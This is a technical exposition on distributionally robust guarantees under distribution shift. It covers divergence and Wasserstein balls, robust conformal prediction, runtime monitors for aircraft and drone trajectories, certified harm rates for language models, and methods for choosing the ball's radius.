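Let $s(z)$ be a score computed from a photograph and its label, with larger values for worse predictions. Write $P_s$ for the distribution of scores when $z$ follows $P$, and $Q_s$ for the distribution when $z$ follows $Q$. Every f-divergence satisfies the data processing inequality:

$$D_f(Q_s \Vert P_s) \le D_f(Q \Vert P).$$

If $Q$ only reweights the inputs of $P$, the likelihood ratio of a score value is the average of $L(z)$ over the inputs with that score. Because $f$ is convex, $f$ of this average is at most the average of $f(L)$, and averaging over all score values proves the inequality. A guarantee for every score distribution within $r$ of $P_s$ therefore covers every input distribution within $r$ of $P$.

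For KL and chi-square, this step doesn't loosen the bound. Given any score distribution in the ball, an adversary can reweight each input by the likelihood ratio of its score. The reweighted input distribution is exactly as far from $P$ as the score distribution is from $P_s$, so both balls have the same worst case for any loss that depends only on the score.

The score ball also allows input distributions far from $P$. The brightening shift has an infinite KL divergence on photographs, but the KL divergence on scores may be small if the network's confidence hardly changes. However, the radius describes the scores of one model, so a second model needs its own radius. Measuring the shift in deployment also requires correct labels, because the score depends on them.

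A Wasserstein distance can grow when inputs become scores. If $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of the score, moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its score by at most $Kd$, so

$$W(Q_s, P_s) \le K\, W(Q, P).$$

With $K = 50$, a $W_1$ shift of 0.01 in the photographs may become a shift of 0.5 in the scores. A developer who wants a guarantee about photographs therefore still needs a good bound on $K$, which is hard to find for a deep network.

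### Prediction sets from held-out scores

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each input and guarantees a minimum *coverage*, the probability that the set contains the correct label. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) extend this guarantee to balls of distributions. For classification, they use the score $s(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to label $y$. The set contains every label whose score is at most a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 2.3$, for example, it contains every label with a probability of at least 10%.

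The threshold comes from $n$ examples not used in training. To allow a miss rate of $t$, the method sorts their scores and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-t) \rceil$. With $n = 999$ and $t = 0.1$, this is the 900th smallest score. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is at most the threshold with probability 90%. This holds for any network, but a poor one produces large sets. The 90% is an average over the whole distribution, so coverage could be much lower for night scenes.

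A miss occurs when the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$, so the formulas for worst-case failure probability over divergence balls also give the worst-case miss rate when the new example comes from a different distribution. Cauchois and colleagues invert these formulas to find the largest miss rate $p$ under the centre for which the worst-case miss rate $q$ is at most $t$. They then set $\tau$ so that a share $1 - p$ of the held-out scores are at or below it. The table gives this share for a coverage target of 90%.

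| Ball | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 95% | no useful threshold |
| KL | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Chi-square | 94.9% | 96.1% |

For total variation, the rule is to add the radius to the target coverage. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) proves this rule. The theory of Cauchois and colleagues excludes total variation because it requires $f$ to grow faster than any linear function. With 1,000 held-out scores and a radius of 0.05, the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 951st.

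At a total variation radius of 0.1, the adversary can replace 10% of the population with examples that have arbitrarily high scores. These examples use up the whole allowance, so $p$ would have to be 0. No finite sample can establish that, so the only safe set contains every label. A KL ball of finite radius never forces $p$ to 0, but it can require a lot of data. At a radius of 0.5, the threshold is the 99.97% quantile, which requires about 3,800 held-out scores.

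Cauchois and colleagues also bound coverage when the shift is larger than the developer assumed. If the developer plans for a KL radius of 0.05 and the true divergence is 0.1, coverage is still at least 86.5%, apart from a small sampling term. The paper's closed form for the chi-square version is worth checking before implementation, because it has a factor of 2 that seems to belong to a divergence defined with an extra factor of one half. With the definition used here, that formula gives the threshold for twice the intended radius, so the error is on the safe side.

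### Estimating the radius from slices of the data

The theorem takes the radius as given. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating it from the variation within the held-out data, reasoning that future data could plausibly differ from the whole sample as much as parts of it do.

Their first algorithm draws many random directions in the space of inputs. For each direction, it considers every slice of the data between two parallel planes that contains at least a chosen share of the examples, such as a third. It then finds the lowest threshold for which, in most directions, even the worst slice reaches the target coverage. Finally, it converts this threshold into a radius. Suppose the target is 90% and only 4% of all held-out scores exceed the threshold. A shift that raises the miss rate from 4% to 10% has a KL divergence of at least 0.034 and a chi-square divergence of at least 0.094, so the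 radius is 0.034 for a KL ball and 0.094 for a chi-square ball.

The second algorithm is faster because it looks for a single bad direction. It splits the held-out data in two and fits a linear regression on one part to find the direction in which scores rise most. It then uses the other part to set the threshold so that slices in this direction have enough coverage. The regression finds the worst direction under strong assumptions, for example when the inputs are Gaussian and the label noise grows along one direction.

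The search over slices determines the threshold, and the radius only describes it. With enough data, coverage on large slices in most directions approaches the target. But for a new camera or a change in how people label the photographs, the guarantee depends on the shift staying within the estimated radius, and the slices provide no evidence that it will. Cauchois and colleagues call their method "still heuristic".

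Cauchois and colleagues tested their method on new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, collected by Recht and colleagues, who followed the original procedures as closely as possible. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 70% of the original data and computed thresholds on the rest, over 20 random splits. The target coverage was 95% for CIFAR-10 and 90% for ImageNet. Ordinary conformal prediction covered only 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images and 80% of the new ImageNet images. Both algorithms, and a variant of the second that uses a classifier instead of a regression, gave higher coverage on both datasets, with prediction sets that were not substantially larger.

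These figures also give a minimum radius for the ball. If the miss rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5% to 12%, the score distribution moved by at least 0.07 in total variation. That exceeds the allowed miss rate of 5%, so a total variation ball containing this shift would have produced sets with all ten labels. The smallest KL radius compatible with the same rise is 0.038, which puts the threshold at about the 98.9% quantile of the calibration scores. A KL ball could therefore have given a useful guarantee where a total variation ball could not, although the true KL divergence may have been larger than this minimum.

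In an earlier experiment on nine regression datasets, Cauchois and colleagues reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Ordinary prediction intervals often fell short of the 95% coverage target, even when the reweighting was mild. Intervals built with a chi-square radius of 0.01 had average coverage above the target on five datasets where the ordinary intervals had fallen short. The measured divergences for these five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, all above the assumed radius, so the theorem did not guarantee this coverage. One explanation is that the scores shifted less than the inputs.

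### Small changes to every input and large changes to a few

Real shifts often combine the two kinds of change in the brightening and new-source examples. The Lévy-Prokhorov ball of Aolaritei and colleagues has a parameter for each, $\varepsilon$ and $r$. The distance between two distributions is the smallest share of the population that has to move further than $\varepsilon$ to turn one into the other, no matter how much further. The ball contains every distribution within distance $r$ of its center.

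Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the adversary can reach any distribution in the ball in two steps. It first moves every input by up to $\varepsilon$, as in a $W_\infty$ ball, and then replaces up to a share $r$ of the population with arbitrary inputs, as in a total variation ball. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the total variation ball, and setting $r = 0$ gives the $W_\infty$ ball. Suppose 95% of the photographs become brighter by 0.01 and the other 5% come from a new camera. A ball with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$ contains the shifted distribution, even though its total variation distance from $P$ is 1 and its KL divergence is infinite.

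If the score has a Lipschitz constant of $K$, the scores lie in a ball of the same kind with parameters $K\varepsilon$ and $r$. The worst-case threshold for a miss rate of $t$ is

$$\text{quantile}_{1 - t + r}(P_s) + K\varepsilon.$$

The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this value in two steps. It first raises every score by $K\varepsilon$. It then takes a share $r$ of the scores, starting just below the $1 - t$ quantile and going upwards, and moves them to the top of the range they occupied. The global parameter $r$ therefore raises the quantile, and the local parameter $\varepsilon$ adds a fixed amount to the threshold. Suppose the 95% quantile of the scores is 3.0. With $t = 0.1$, $r = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 20$, the threshold is 3.2, so the set includes labels with a probability of at least 4.1% instead of 5.0%. If the best available bound on $K$ were 1,000, the threshold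 would be 13 and the set would include any label with a probability above about two in a million.

The experiments avoid this problem by not using the Lipschitz constant. On MNIST and ImageNet, Aolaritei and colleagues added random noise of up to $u$ to every pixel value and changed a share of the labels to neighbouring ones. They set $r$ to the share of changed labels and replaced $K$ with 2 because they found the estimated constant too loose. As the noise grew, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell further below its 90% target, while the new method's coverage stayed above the target in all three noise settings. A chi-square ball also reached the target after the researchers tuned its radius for each setting. Its prediction sets were similar in size to the new method's on ImageNet and larger on MNIST. These results support using a ball of this shape, but without a proved value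 of $K$ they do not provide a certificate over a ball of photographs.

The third dataset, iWildCam, contains animal photographs from automatic cameras, and its test images come from cameras at new locations. Aolaritei and colleagues tried a grid of values for the two parameters. Among the pairs that reached 90% coverage, the smallest sets contained about 7 of the 182 possible labels. So a fairly small ball around the scores can be enough for this real shift. But the researchers found suitable pairs by measuring coverage on the shifted images, and they leave estimating the parameters automatically to future work.

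### Raising the quantile or adding to it

A held-out sample also differs from the population it was drawn from. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two corrections for this. Conformal prediction takes a higher quantile of the sample, while the Wasserstein method keeps the original quantile and adds to it the radius of a $W_\infty$ ball around the sampled scores.

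Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over possible held-out samples, so an unlucky sample may give coverage below the target. Long and colleagues require the stronger guarantee that coverage is at least 90% with 95% confidence over the draw of the sample. The exact conformal version needs at least 29 held-out scores, because the largest of 29 scores falls below the true 90% quantile with probability $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. For 99% coverage at the same confidence, it needs 299 scores. With fewer scores than required, the threshold is infinite.

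The Wasserstein threshold is finite for any sample size, but proving that its radius is large enough requires knowing the lowest density of the scores over their range. This density matters because where scores are sparse, a small increase in the quantile level produces a large increase in the score. Developers usually don't know the lowest density, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, their density has no positive lower bound. If developers tune the radius instead, the confidence statement about the true distribution no longer follows.

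In simulations with 1,000 scores from each of five distributions, a simple conformal correction overshot the true 90% quantile by 4% to 22%, while Wasserstein thresholds overshot by 3% to 10%. This comparison favors the Wasserstein method because the researchers picked radii that reached the required confidence in the simulations, which a developer with a single sample cannot do, and because they did not use the exact conformal correction. For exponentially distributed scores, the true quantile is 2.30. The simple conformal correction gave 2.80 on average and the Wasserstein method gave 2.48, while the exact conformal correction would give about 2.47. Long and colleagues reasonably recommend conformal prediction as the default and see a role for the Wasserstein threshold when data are very scarce.

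If the scores in deployment may also move by up to $\eta$ in $W_\infty$, both methods add $\eta$ to the threshold, but the developer has to supply $\eta$.

### Monitors for behaviour over time

The same construction works when the input is a whole trajectory, such as the path of an aircraft. Engineers often develop such systems in a simulator, so the ball is centred on the distribution of simulated trajectories, and the shifted distribution is the one encountered in deployment. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, build monitors that observe the start of a trajectory and predict whether the full trajectory will meet a requirement.

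They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. It combines conditions such as "the height is at least 60 feet" with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their example for an F-16 aircraft is

$$G_{[0,105]}\,(h \ge 60),$$

which means that the height $h$ must be at least 60 feet at every time step from 0 to 105. The logic also assigns each trajectory a margin. For this formula, the margin is the lowest value of $h - 60$ along the trajectory, and a positive margin means that the aircraft meets the requirement.

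At time step 100, a recurrent neural network predicts the last five heights, which gives a predicted margin. The score is the predicted margin minus the true one, so it is high when the prediction was too optimistic. From 2,000 simulated trajectories and an assumed radius, the monitor computes a threshold $\tau$ such that, in deployment,

$$\Pr(\text{true margin} \ge \text{predicted margin} - \tau) \ge 1 - t.$$

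If the predicted margin exceeds $\tau$, the monitor reports that the flight will meet the requirement.

In the example, Zhao and colleagues took one simulated flight and added independent random noise to the height at each step. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the simulator and 3.5 feet in deployment. With a target of 80% and a total variation radius of 0.142, the threshold is the 94.2nd percentile of the simulated scores. They repeated the experiment 50 times with 100 deployed flights each. The robust monitor reached the target coverage, but the ordinary conformal monitor did not.

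This example shows why it helps to draw the ball around scores. The two noise levels are close, but the difference accumulates over 106 time steps, and the total variation distance between the full trajectories is at least 0.46. A ball of that radius around the trajectories would be useless with an allowed failure rate of 0.2. The theorem assumes a ball around trajectories, but the experiment only has to account for the shift in scores, which is much smaller. Each formula produces a different score, so each needs its own estimate of the radius.

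To validate the method, Zhao and colleagues estimated the radius by fitting smooth densities to scores from both the simulator and deployment. This procedure does not bound the estimation error. An engineer who already has trajectories from deployment could also calibrate on them directly, without a ball. The robust monitor is more useful before such trajectories are available, but then the radius must be chosen another way.

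The inequality in Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over all flights, although they state that the requirement holds with probability at least $1 - t$ whenever the monitor gives a positive verdict. Under the inequality, at most 20% of all flights receive a positive verdict and then violate the requirement. If the monitor gives a positive verdict on only half of the flights, up to 40% of those verdicts could be wrong.

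A second kind of monitor bounds each condition at each future time step separately, so an operator can see which part of the formula is at risk. This makes it more cautious, and in the F-16 example it reached 80% coverage even without a correction for the shift. The 2025 work also extends the monitors to groups of drones, using a spatial logic that can require, for example, that every drone stay within reach of another. In the drone case study, the shift is a change in reference speed from 6 to 5.9.

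### Harm scores for language models

A language model fits this scheme if someone can score its responses. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts from a reference distribution, generates a response to each and has a classifier label the responses as harmful or harmless. The data processing inequality also holds when the model samples its responses at random, as long as the model and its settings stay the same. So if the new prompt distribution lies within a ball around the reference distribution, the new score distribution lies within a ball of the same radius around the reference scores' distribution, and the developer can treat the model as a black box.

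If the classifier labels 20 of the 10,000 responses as harmful, a 99% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 0.33%. Over a KL ball of radius 0.1, the worst-case harm rate is about 5.4%. The certificate only covers what the classifier labels as harmful, so it doesn't account for harmful responses the classifier misses.

Conversations are harder because users respond to what the model writes, which makes each conversation a trajectory. KL divergences add up along a trajectory, so if users' messages shift by a KL divergence of 0.05 at each of ten turns, the whole conversation can shift by 0.5. If 0.33% is now a bound on the share of conversations that contain a harmful response, the worst case at radius 0.5 is about 17%.

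A ball around the prompt distribution can also describe the shift too strictly. If an application adds the same new sentence to the start of every prompt, the KL divergence may be infinite even though the responses hardly change. Drawing the ball around the distribution of harm scores avoids this, but if the score is only "harmful" or "harmless", the specification becomes circular. A total variation radius of 0.05 then assumes that the harm rate will rise by at most 5 percentage points. A graded score makes the assumption less direct, but the developer still needs evidence about how the scores will shift.

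A Wasserstein ball over prompts requires a distance between texts. The number of edited words is easy to compute, but inserting "not" is one edit, while a harmless paraphrase may take twenty. A distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, handles paraphrases better. But as with feature distances between photographs, two prompts can be very close and still lead to very different responses.

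The developer must also bound how fast the harm score can change with this distance. If the distance counts edited words, a score between 0 and 1 changes by at most 1 per edit, so an average of 0.05 edits per prompt raises the expected score by at most 0.05. This bound is valid, but it in effect assumes that a single edit can turn any harmless response into a harmful one. At an average of one edit per prompt, it only limits the increase to 1, which the score's range already guarantees. A better bound would need a proof that most prompts can be edited several times without the response becoming harmful, or a model that randomises its prompts as smoothing adds noise to images.

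Multiple-choice questions do not require a distance between texts, because the model can score each answer option and return those whose scores fall below a threshold. Long and colleagues test conformal and Wasserstein thresholds on this task, among others, and their balls contain distributions of scores. Open-ended responses have no short list of options to choose from.

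## How large a radius sampling error requires

The radius of a ball can cover sampling error, the difference between the developers' finite sample and the population it came from. It can also cover distribution shift, the difference between that population and the one in deployment. Collecting more data from the same source reduces sampling error but not distribution shift.

Write $P$ for the population and $\hat P_n$ for the distribution that gives each of $n$ sampled inputs a weight of $1/n$. Wasserstein distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so

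$$W_1(Q, \hat P_n) \le W_1(Q, P) + W_1(P, \hat P_n).$$

A ball around the sample therefore covers every shift of size up to $r$ if its radius is at least $r$ plus the sampling error $W_1(P, \hat P_n)$. How much the sampling error adds to the radius depends on what the guarantee has to cover.

### Making the ball large enough to contain the population

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose the radius so that the ball around the sample contains the population with probability at least $1 - \beta$. When it does, the worst-case risk over the ball is at least the true risk. This holds for every loss and every model at once, so developers can use the same sample to train the network and to certify it.

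The radius comes from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For inputs with $d > 2$ coordinates and a large enough sample, it is

$$r_n = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how quickly the population's tails fall off. The theorem requires light tails, which bounded pixel values always have.

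The exponent $1/d$ makes this radius almost useless for images. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, and $60{,}000^{-1/784}$ is about 0.986. Going from one image to 60,000 reduces this factor by only 1.4%. Halving the radius takes $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, times as much data.

No proof can give a faster rate that holds for every population. Fournier and Guillin show this with a uniform distribution on a cube, where a sample of $n$ points leaves many small regions empty. The same idea applies to 784-pixel images of pure noise, in which every pixel value is uniform between 0 and 1. Let the distance between two images be the largest change in any pixel. The images within 0.49 of a given one fill at most $0.98^{784}$ of the space, so less than 1% of the population is within that distance of any of 60,000 sample images. The other 99% must move at least 0.49 to reach a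 sample image, which makes $W_1(P, \hat P_n)$ at least 0.48. The largest $W_1$ radius at which a 5% failure limit can hold under this distance is far smaller, at 0.05.

Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than noise does. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the convergence rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the population, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. Roughly, if covering nearly all of the population with sets of diameter $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-s}$ sets, then $W_1(P, \hat P_n)$ shrinks like $n^{-1/s}$ for $s > 2$. With an intrinsic dimension of 15, the factor $n^{-1/s}$ for 60,000 images would be 0.48 instead of 0.986. Halving this factor would still take about 33,000 times as much data, or two billion images.

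Extrapolating the rate from small samples is also risky. Weed and Bach show that the distance between the empirical and true distributions can fall quickly at first and much more slowly later. For example, tightly clustered data look like a handful of points until the sample is large enough to reveal the variation within each cluster. Choosing a better centre than the empirical distribution doesn't help either, because their lower bound applies to any distribution on at most $n$ points.

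The argument fails if changing a label has infinite transport cost. The share of stop signs in a sample rarely matches the share in the population exactly, and any mismatch puts the population outside the ball at every radius.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the radius too conservative in practice. The constants are larger than necessary, and the formula uses nothing from the data except the number of samples. The worst-case risk can also exceed the true risk even when the population distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend calibrating the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation instead. This may well give a better model, but the containment theorem no longer guarantees the resulting bound.

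### Bounding the losses of a class of models

The containment argument proves more than a certificate needs. By a classical duality theorem, $W_1(P, \hat P_n)$ is the largest difference between a function's averages under $P$ and $\hat P_n$, taken over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. One such function is the distance from an image to the nearest sample image. Its average is 0 on the sample and at least 0.48 on the population of noise images. A developer only has to bound the losses of the models under consideration. Few of these losses should behave like this function, although the loss of a network that has memorised its training images might.

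Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses this difference to reduce the radius to about $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, every model in the class then satisfies

$$E_P[\ell] \le \sup_{W_p(Q, \hat P_n) \le r_n} E_Q[\ell] + \epsilon_n,$$

where $p$ is 1 or 2 and the remainder $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$, again up to logarithmic factors. The population may lie far outside this ball.

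The proof starts with a condition on the population called a transportation-information inequality. For some constant $\tau$, every distribution $Q$ must satisfy

$$W_p(Q, P) \le \sqrt{\tau\, KL(Q \Vert P)}.$$

For $W_1$, any population whose inputs are at most 1 apart satisfies this with $\tau = 2$. The condition for $W_2$ is more demanding. For a single loss with Lipschitz constant $K$, the $W_1$ inequality implies that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

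$$E_P[\ell] \le E_{\hat P_n}[\ell] + K\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}.$$

The square root acts as the radius in the Lipschitz bound. With 60,000 images and 99% confidence, it is about 0.012, regardless of the number of pixels.

Going from this inequality to a ball requires further conditions. For $W_1$, Gao assumes that the loss approaches its steepest slope infinitely far from the data, because the worst-case risk then equals the Lipschitz bound. Image classifiers don't meet this condition because pixel values are bounded. The Lipschitz bound still holds for them, but the worst-case risk over the ball may fall below it and be too small to cover the sampling error. A larger radius can sometimes fix this. For example, in a newsvendor problem where unsold and missing items have different costs, Gao multiplies the radius by the ratio of the larger cost to the smaller.

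For $W_2$, the loss must be smooth, which again excludes ReLU networks. Neither version covers the 0-1 loss.

A small radius also requires a simple enough class of models. A standard counting argument gives a radius of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ for $m$ adjustable weights. With a million weights and 60,000 images, this is about 4 before constants, while no two images are more than 1 apart. A finer argument removes the dependence on dimension for linear models with bounded weights. For a two-layer network with $h$ hidden neurons, Gao obtains a radius of order $\sqrt{h/n}$, assuming smooth activations, bounded output weights and perpendicular first-layer weight vectors of length 1. The result is good evidence that the number of input coordinates need not determine the radius, but it doesn't certify a typical deep network.

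A developer with a finished network can avoid these conditions by centring the ball on the population distribution and adding the same Hoeffding term as in the earlier Wasserstein certificates. The radius then has to cover only the distribution shift. For a loss between 0 and $M$, the Hoeffding term is about $0.006M$ with 60,000 fresh inputs and 99% confidence.

### Many independent draws from one uncertain distribution

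Some systems face many independent draws of the same uncertain quantity, such as the noise that disturbs a drone at each time step. A ball around the distribution of whole noise sequences also contains distributions under which the draws depend on each other. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) exclude these in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure* by putting the Wasserstein ball around the distribution of a single draw. The adversary chooses one distribution from this ball, and all $N$ draws come from it independently.

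Dropping the requirement that draws be independent and identically distributed can double the worst-case expected loss. In one example, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2$ for two draws, the centre distribution puts all its weight on 0, and the transport cost is the squared distance, with a budget of $\rho$ per draw. If the draws are independent and share a distribution, the expected loss equals their variance, which is at most $\rho$. An ordinary ball for the pair needs a budget of $2\rho$ to contain all these distributions, but it then also allows $x_1 = \sqrt\rho$ and $x_2 = -\sqrt\rho$ every time, which gives a loss of $2\rho$.

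This smaller set is harder to optimise over because it isn't convex. Mixing two distributions of independent draws usually produces draws that depend on each other, so the standard duality argument fails. Kharitenko and colleagues therefore construct a sequence of convex problems whose values are upper bounds on the worst-case risk. Each bound is at least as tight as the one before, and for concave losses the bounds converge to the true value.

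The $N$ draws are inputs to the loss, not training samples, so the method doesn't change the amount of data needed to estimate the distribution of one draw. But it lets developers work in a much lower dimension. A sequence of 100 noise values has 100 coordinates, so a ball that has to contain the population distribution of sequences may need a radius that shrinks only like $n^{-1/100}$, compared with Fournier and Guillin's rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for a single noise value. The developer has to justify assuming that the draws are independent, since the set excludes dependent noise, such as a gust of wind that lasts for several time steps.

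### Divergence balls around a sample

A KL ball around a sample never contains a continuous population, and neither does a Hellinger ball of radius below 1, so collecting more data doesn't help. Digital images are discrete, but $KL(P \Vert \hat P_n)$ is still infinite if any possible image is missing from the sample.

Yet a divergence ball whose radius shrinks like $1/n$ can give a valid bound on the average loss in large samples. It only has to contain some reweighting of the sample whose average loss is at least the true one. Let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat V$ be the mean and variance of the losses in the sample. For a small chi-square radius $r$, the worst-case average over reweightings is $\hat\mu + \sqrt{r \hat V}$. Setting $r = u^2/n$ gives

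$$\hat\mu + u\sqrt{\frac{\hat V}{n}},$$

which is the upper confidence limit from the central limit theorem. For 95% confidence, $u = 1.645$ and the radius is $2.71/n$. If 1% of 10,000 test photographs fail, the radius is 0.00027 and the bound on the failure probability is 1.16%.

Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses KL in the reverse direction, $KL(\hat P_n \Vert Q)$, and restricts the ball to reweightings of the sample. The smallest and largest average losses over the ball form a confidence interval. For a two-sided 95% interval, the radius is $3.84/(2n)$, where 3.84 is the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Kuhn and colleagues note that intervals of this type are usually asymmetric, which suits rare failures. With 10 failures in 10,000 tests, the interval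 runs from 0.05% to 0.175%, extending further above the observed 0.1% than below it.

*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) extends the result to every f-divergence whose $f$ is smooth near 1. In large samples, the radius depends on $f$ only through its curvature at 1, so the KL radius is half the chi-square radius for the same confidence. The extension does not cover total variation because its $f$ has a kink at 1.

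These guarantees are asymptotic, and they can be badly wrong when failures are rare. If no photograph in the sample fails, no reweighting of the sample contains a failure, so the bound is zero at every radius even though the true failure probability may be positive.

Developers also can't cover both a shift and sampling error by adding their radii, because the chi-square divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose again that 1% of 10,000 photographs are failures, and that the developer wants to cover every shift within a chi-square radius of 0.1 of the population. If the true failure probability is 1.16%, the worst case over that ball is 4.56%. A ball around the sample needs a radius of about 0.128 to give the same worst case. The increase of 0.028 over the original 0.1 is about a hundred times the radius of 0.00027 that covers sampling error alone.

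### Centring on the population and counting the tests

A simpler approach, which Weber and colleagues use with the Hellinger distance, is to centre the ball on the population and handle sampling error separately. For failure probabilities, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on $p$ and substitutes it into the formula for the worst-case failure probability $q$. The formula increases with $p$ until $q$ reaches 1, so whenever the bound on $p$ holds, the result bounds the failure probability under every distribution in the ball. With an exact binomial bound, this works for any sample size and for tests without failures, and the number of pixels doesn't matter.

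Suppose a classifier passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its failure probability were 0.1%, the chance of this would be $0.999^{3000}$, or just under 5%. The developer can therefore claim $p < 0.1\%$ at 95% confidence. Over a chi-square ball of radius 0.1, the worst-case failure probability is then at most

$$0.001 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 1.1\%.$$

The guarantee over the ball is eleven times weaker than the one for the population. To certify 0.1% over the ball, the developer has to show that $p$ is at most 0.00098%, which takes about 306,000 tests without a failure. One failure would raise the number to about 484,000.

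The following table gives the number of failure-free tests needed at 95% confidence.

| Limit on the failure probability | Population only | Chi-square ball, radius 0.1 | KL ball, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 220 | about 1,100 |
| 1% | 299 | about 3,600 | about 18 million |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 306,000 | about $2 \times 10^{47}$ |

For a small limit $t$, the population alone requires about $3/t$ tests. Over the chi-square ball, $q$ is close to $\sqrt{rp}$ when $p$ is very small, so the requirement rises to about $3r/t^2$ tests, and a limit ten times stricter takes a hundred times as many. Over the KL ball, the number of tests grows exponentially in $r/t$, because even a small KL radius allows an adversary to make a very rare failure vastly more common. No number of tests can establish a 0.1% limit over total variation or Hellinger balls of radius 0.1, since their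 worst-case failure probabilities are 10% and 2% even when $p = 0$.

The columns compare shifts of different sizes. With the same 306,000 tests and 0.1% limit, the largest KL radius the developer can support is about 0.0036. At that radius, the KL ball allows the failure probability to rise from 0.00098% to 0.1%, the same increase that the chi-square ball of radius 0.1 allows.

Shrinking the chi-square radius from 0.1 to 0.01 greatly cuts the testing needed to certify a 0.1% failure rate, to about 36,000 failure-free tests. But the developer needs evidence that the deployment distribution lies within the smaller ball, which further tests on the original population can't provide.

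## Choosing a radius for shifts in deployment

Tests on the original population cannot show how far the inputs will shift in deployment. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that training data alone offer no principled way to set a robustness parameter, so choosing the radius requires other information.

The radius must be in a unit that people who know the deployment can judge, such as the share of inputs from a new camera. There must also be evidence that the deployment distribution will stay inside the ball, and the certified bound must still be useful at that radius. These requirements conflict. A total variation radius of 0.3 may well cover everything that changes when a driving system moves to a new city, but for a classifier with a 1% failure rate, it guarantees only that the failure rate after the move will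 be at most 31%.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Expert estimates of how much each feature may change | Transport costs and a radius | The estimates may be wrong |
| Measurement | Unlabelled inputs from deployment | An estimated distance | Estimates are poor in high dimension |
| Held-out tuning | Data from the original population | A model and its robustness parameter | No information about deployment |
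| Combining sources | Several datasets, each with its own radius | A smaller ambiguity set | Several radii to justify |
| Robust satisficing | A tolerated loss | A limit on how fast the loss grows with distance | The reader must supply the distance |

### Asking experts about each feature

*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) derives the radius and the transport cost from questions that a domain expert can answer. In one example, a model predicts the risk of homelessness from survey answers. Rewording a question can change the answers without changing who becomes homeless. The paper therefore assigns an infinite transport cost to label changes, which keeps the label proportions fixed.

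For each numerical feature, the expert states a probability $\rho$ that the feature will change by at most $u$. Sun and colleagues assume that the change follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and has exponentially falling tails. The cost per unit of change is then

$$\frac{-\log(1-\rho)}{u}.$$

For a categorical feature with $C$ possible values, the expert gives the probability $\rho$ that the value stays the same, and the cost of changing it is $\log\big(\rho(C-1)/(1-\rho)\big)$. The radius is $-\log\theta$, where the developer picks $\theta$ between 0 and 1. A smaller $\theta$ gives a larger ball.

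Suppose an expert is 90% sure that reported monthly income will change by at most 200 dollars. The transport cost is then 0.0115 per dollar of change. If employment status has three possible values and stays the same with probability 80%, the transport cost of changing it is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. With $\theta = 0.5$, the radius is 0.69, which allows either a 60-dollar change in everyone's reported income or a change in employment status for a third of the people.

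Of these methods, this one is the best at producing a unit people can judge. But $\theta$ is not, in general, the probability that the deployment distribution falls outside the ball, although it looks like it. The two are equal when only one question is reworded and the rewording moves everyone's answer by the same amount. The $W_1$ distance is then the transport cost of that move, which under the Laplace assumption exceeds the radius with probability exactly $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.05$, the ball therefore contains the deployment distribution with probability 95%. If ten questions shift independently in this way, their costs add up and the probability falls to about 0.1%. Restoring it to 95% would require raising the radius from 3.0 to 15.7.

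The problem matters less for training, where $\theta$ only has to produce a good model. Sun and colleagues report that their method raised the worst-case AUC by up to 48% compared with an earlier robust method that treats all features alike, and that it still performed well when the expert estimates were imprecise. These results support using the weights, but they don't test whether the ball contains the deployment distribution.

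The method also requires features that an expert can interpret. An engineer may be able to judge how much brightness, blur or the share of night scenes will change, but nobody can usefully judge this for a single pixel.

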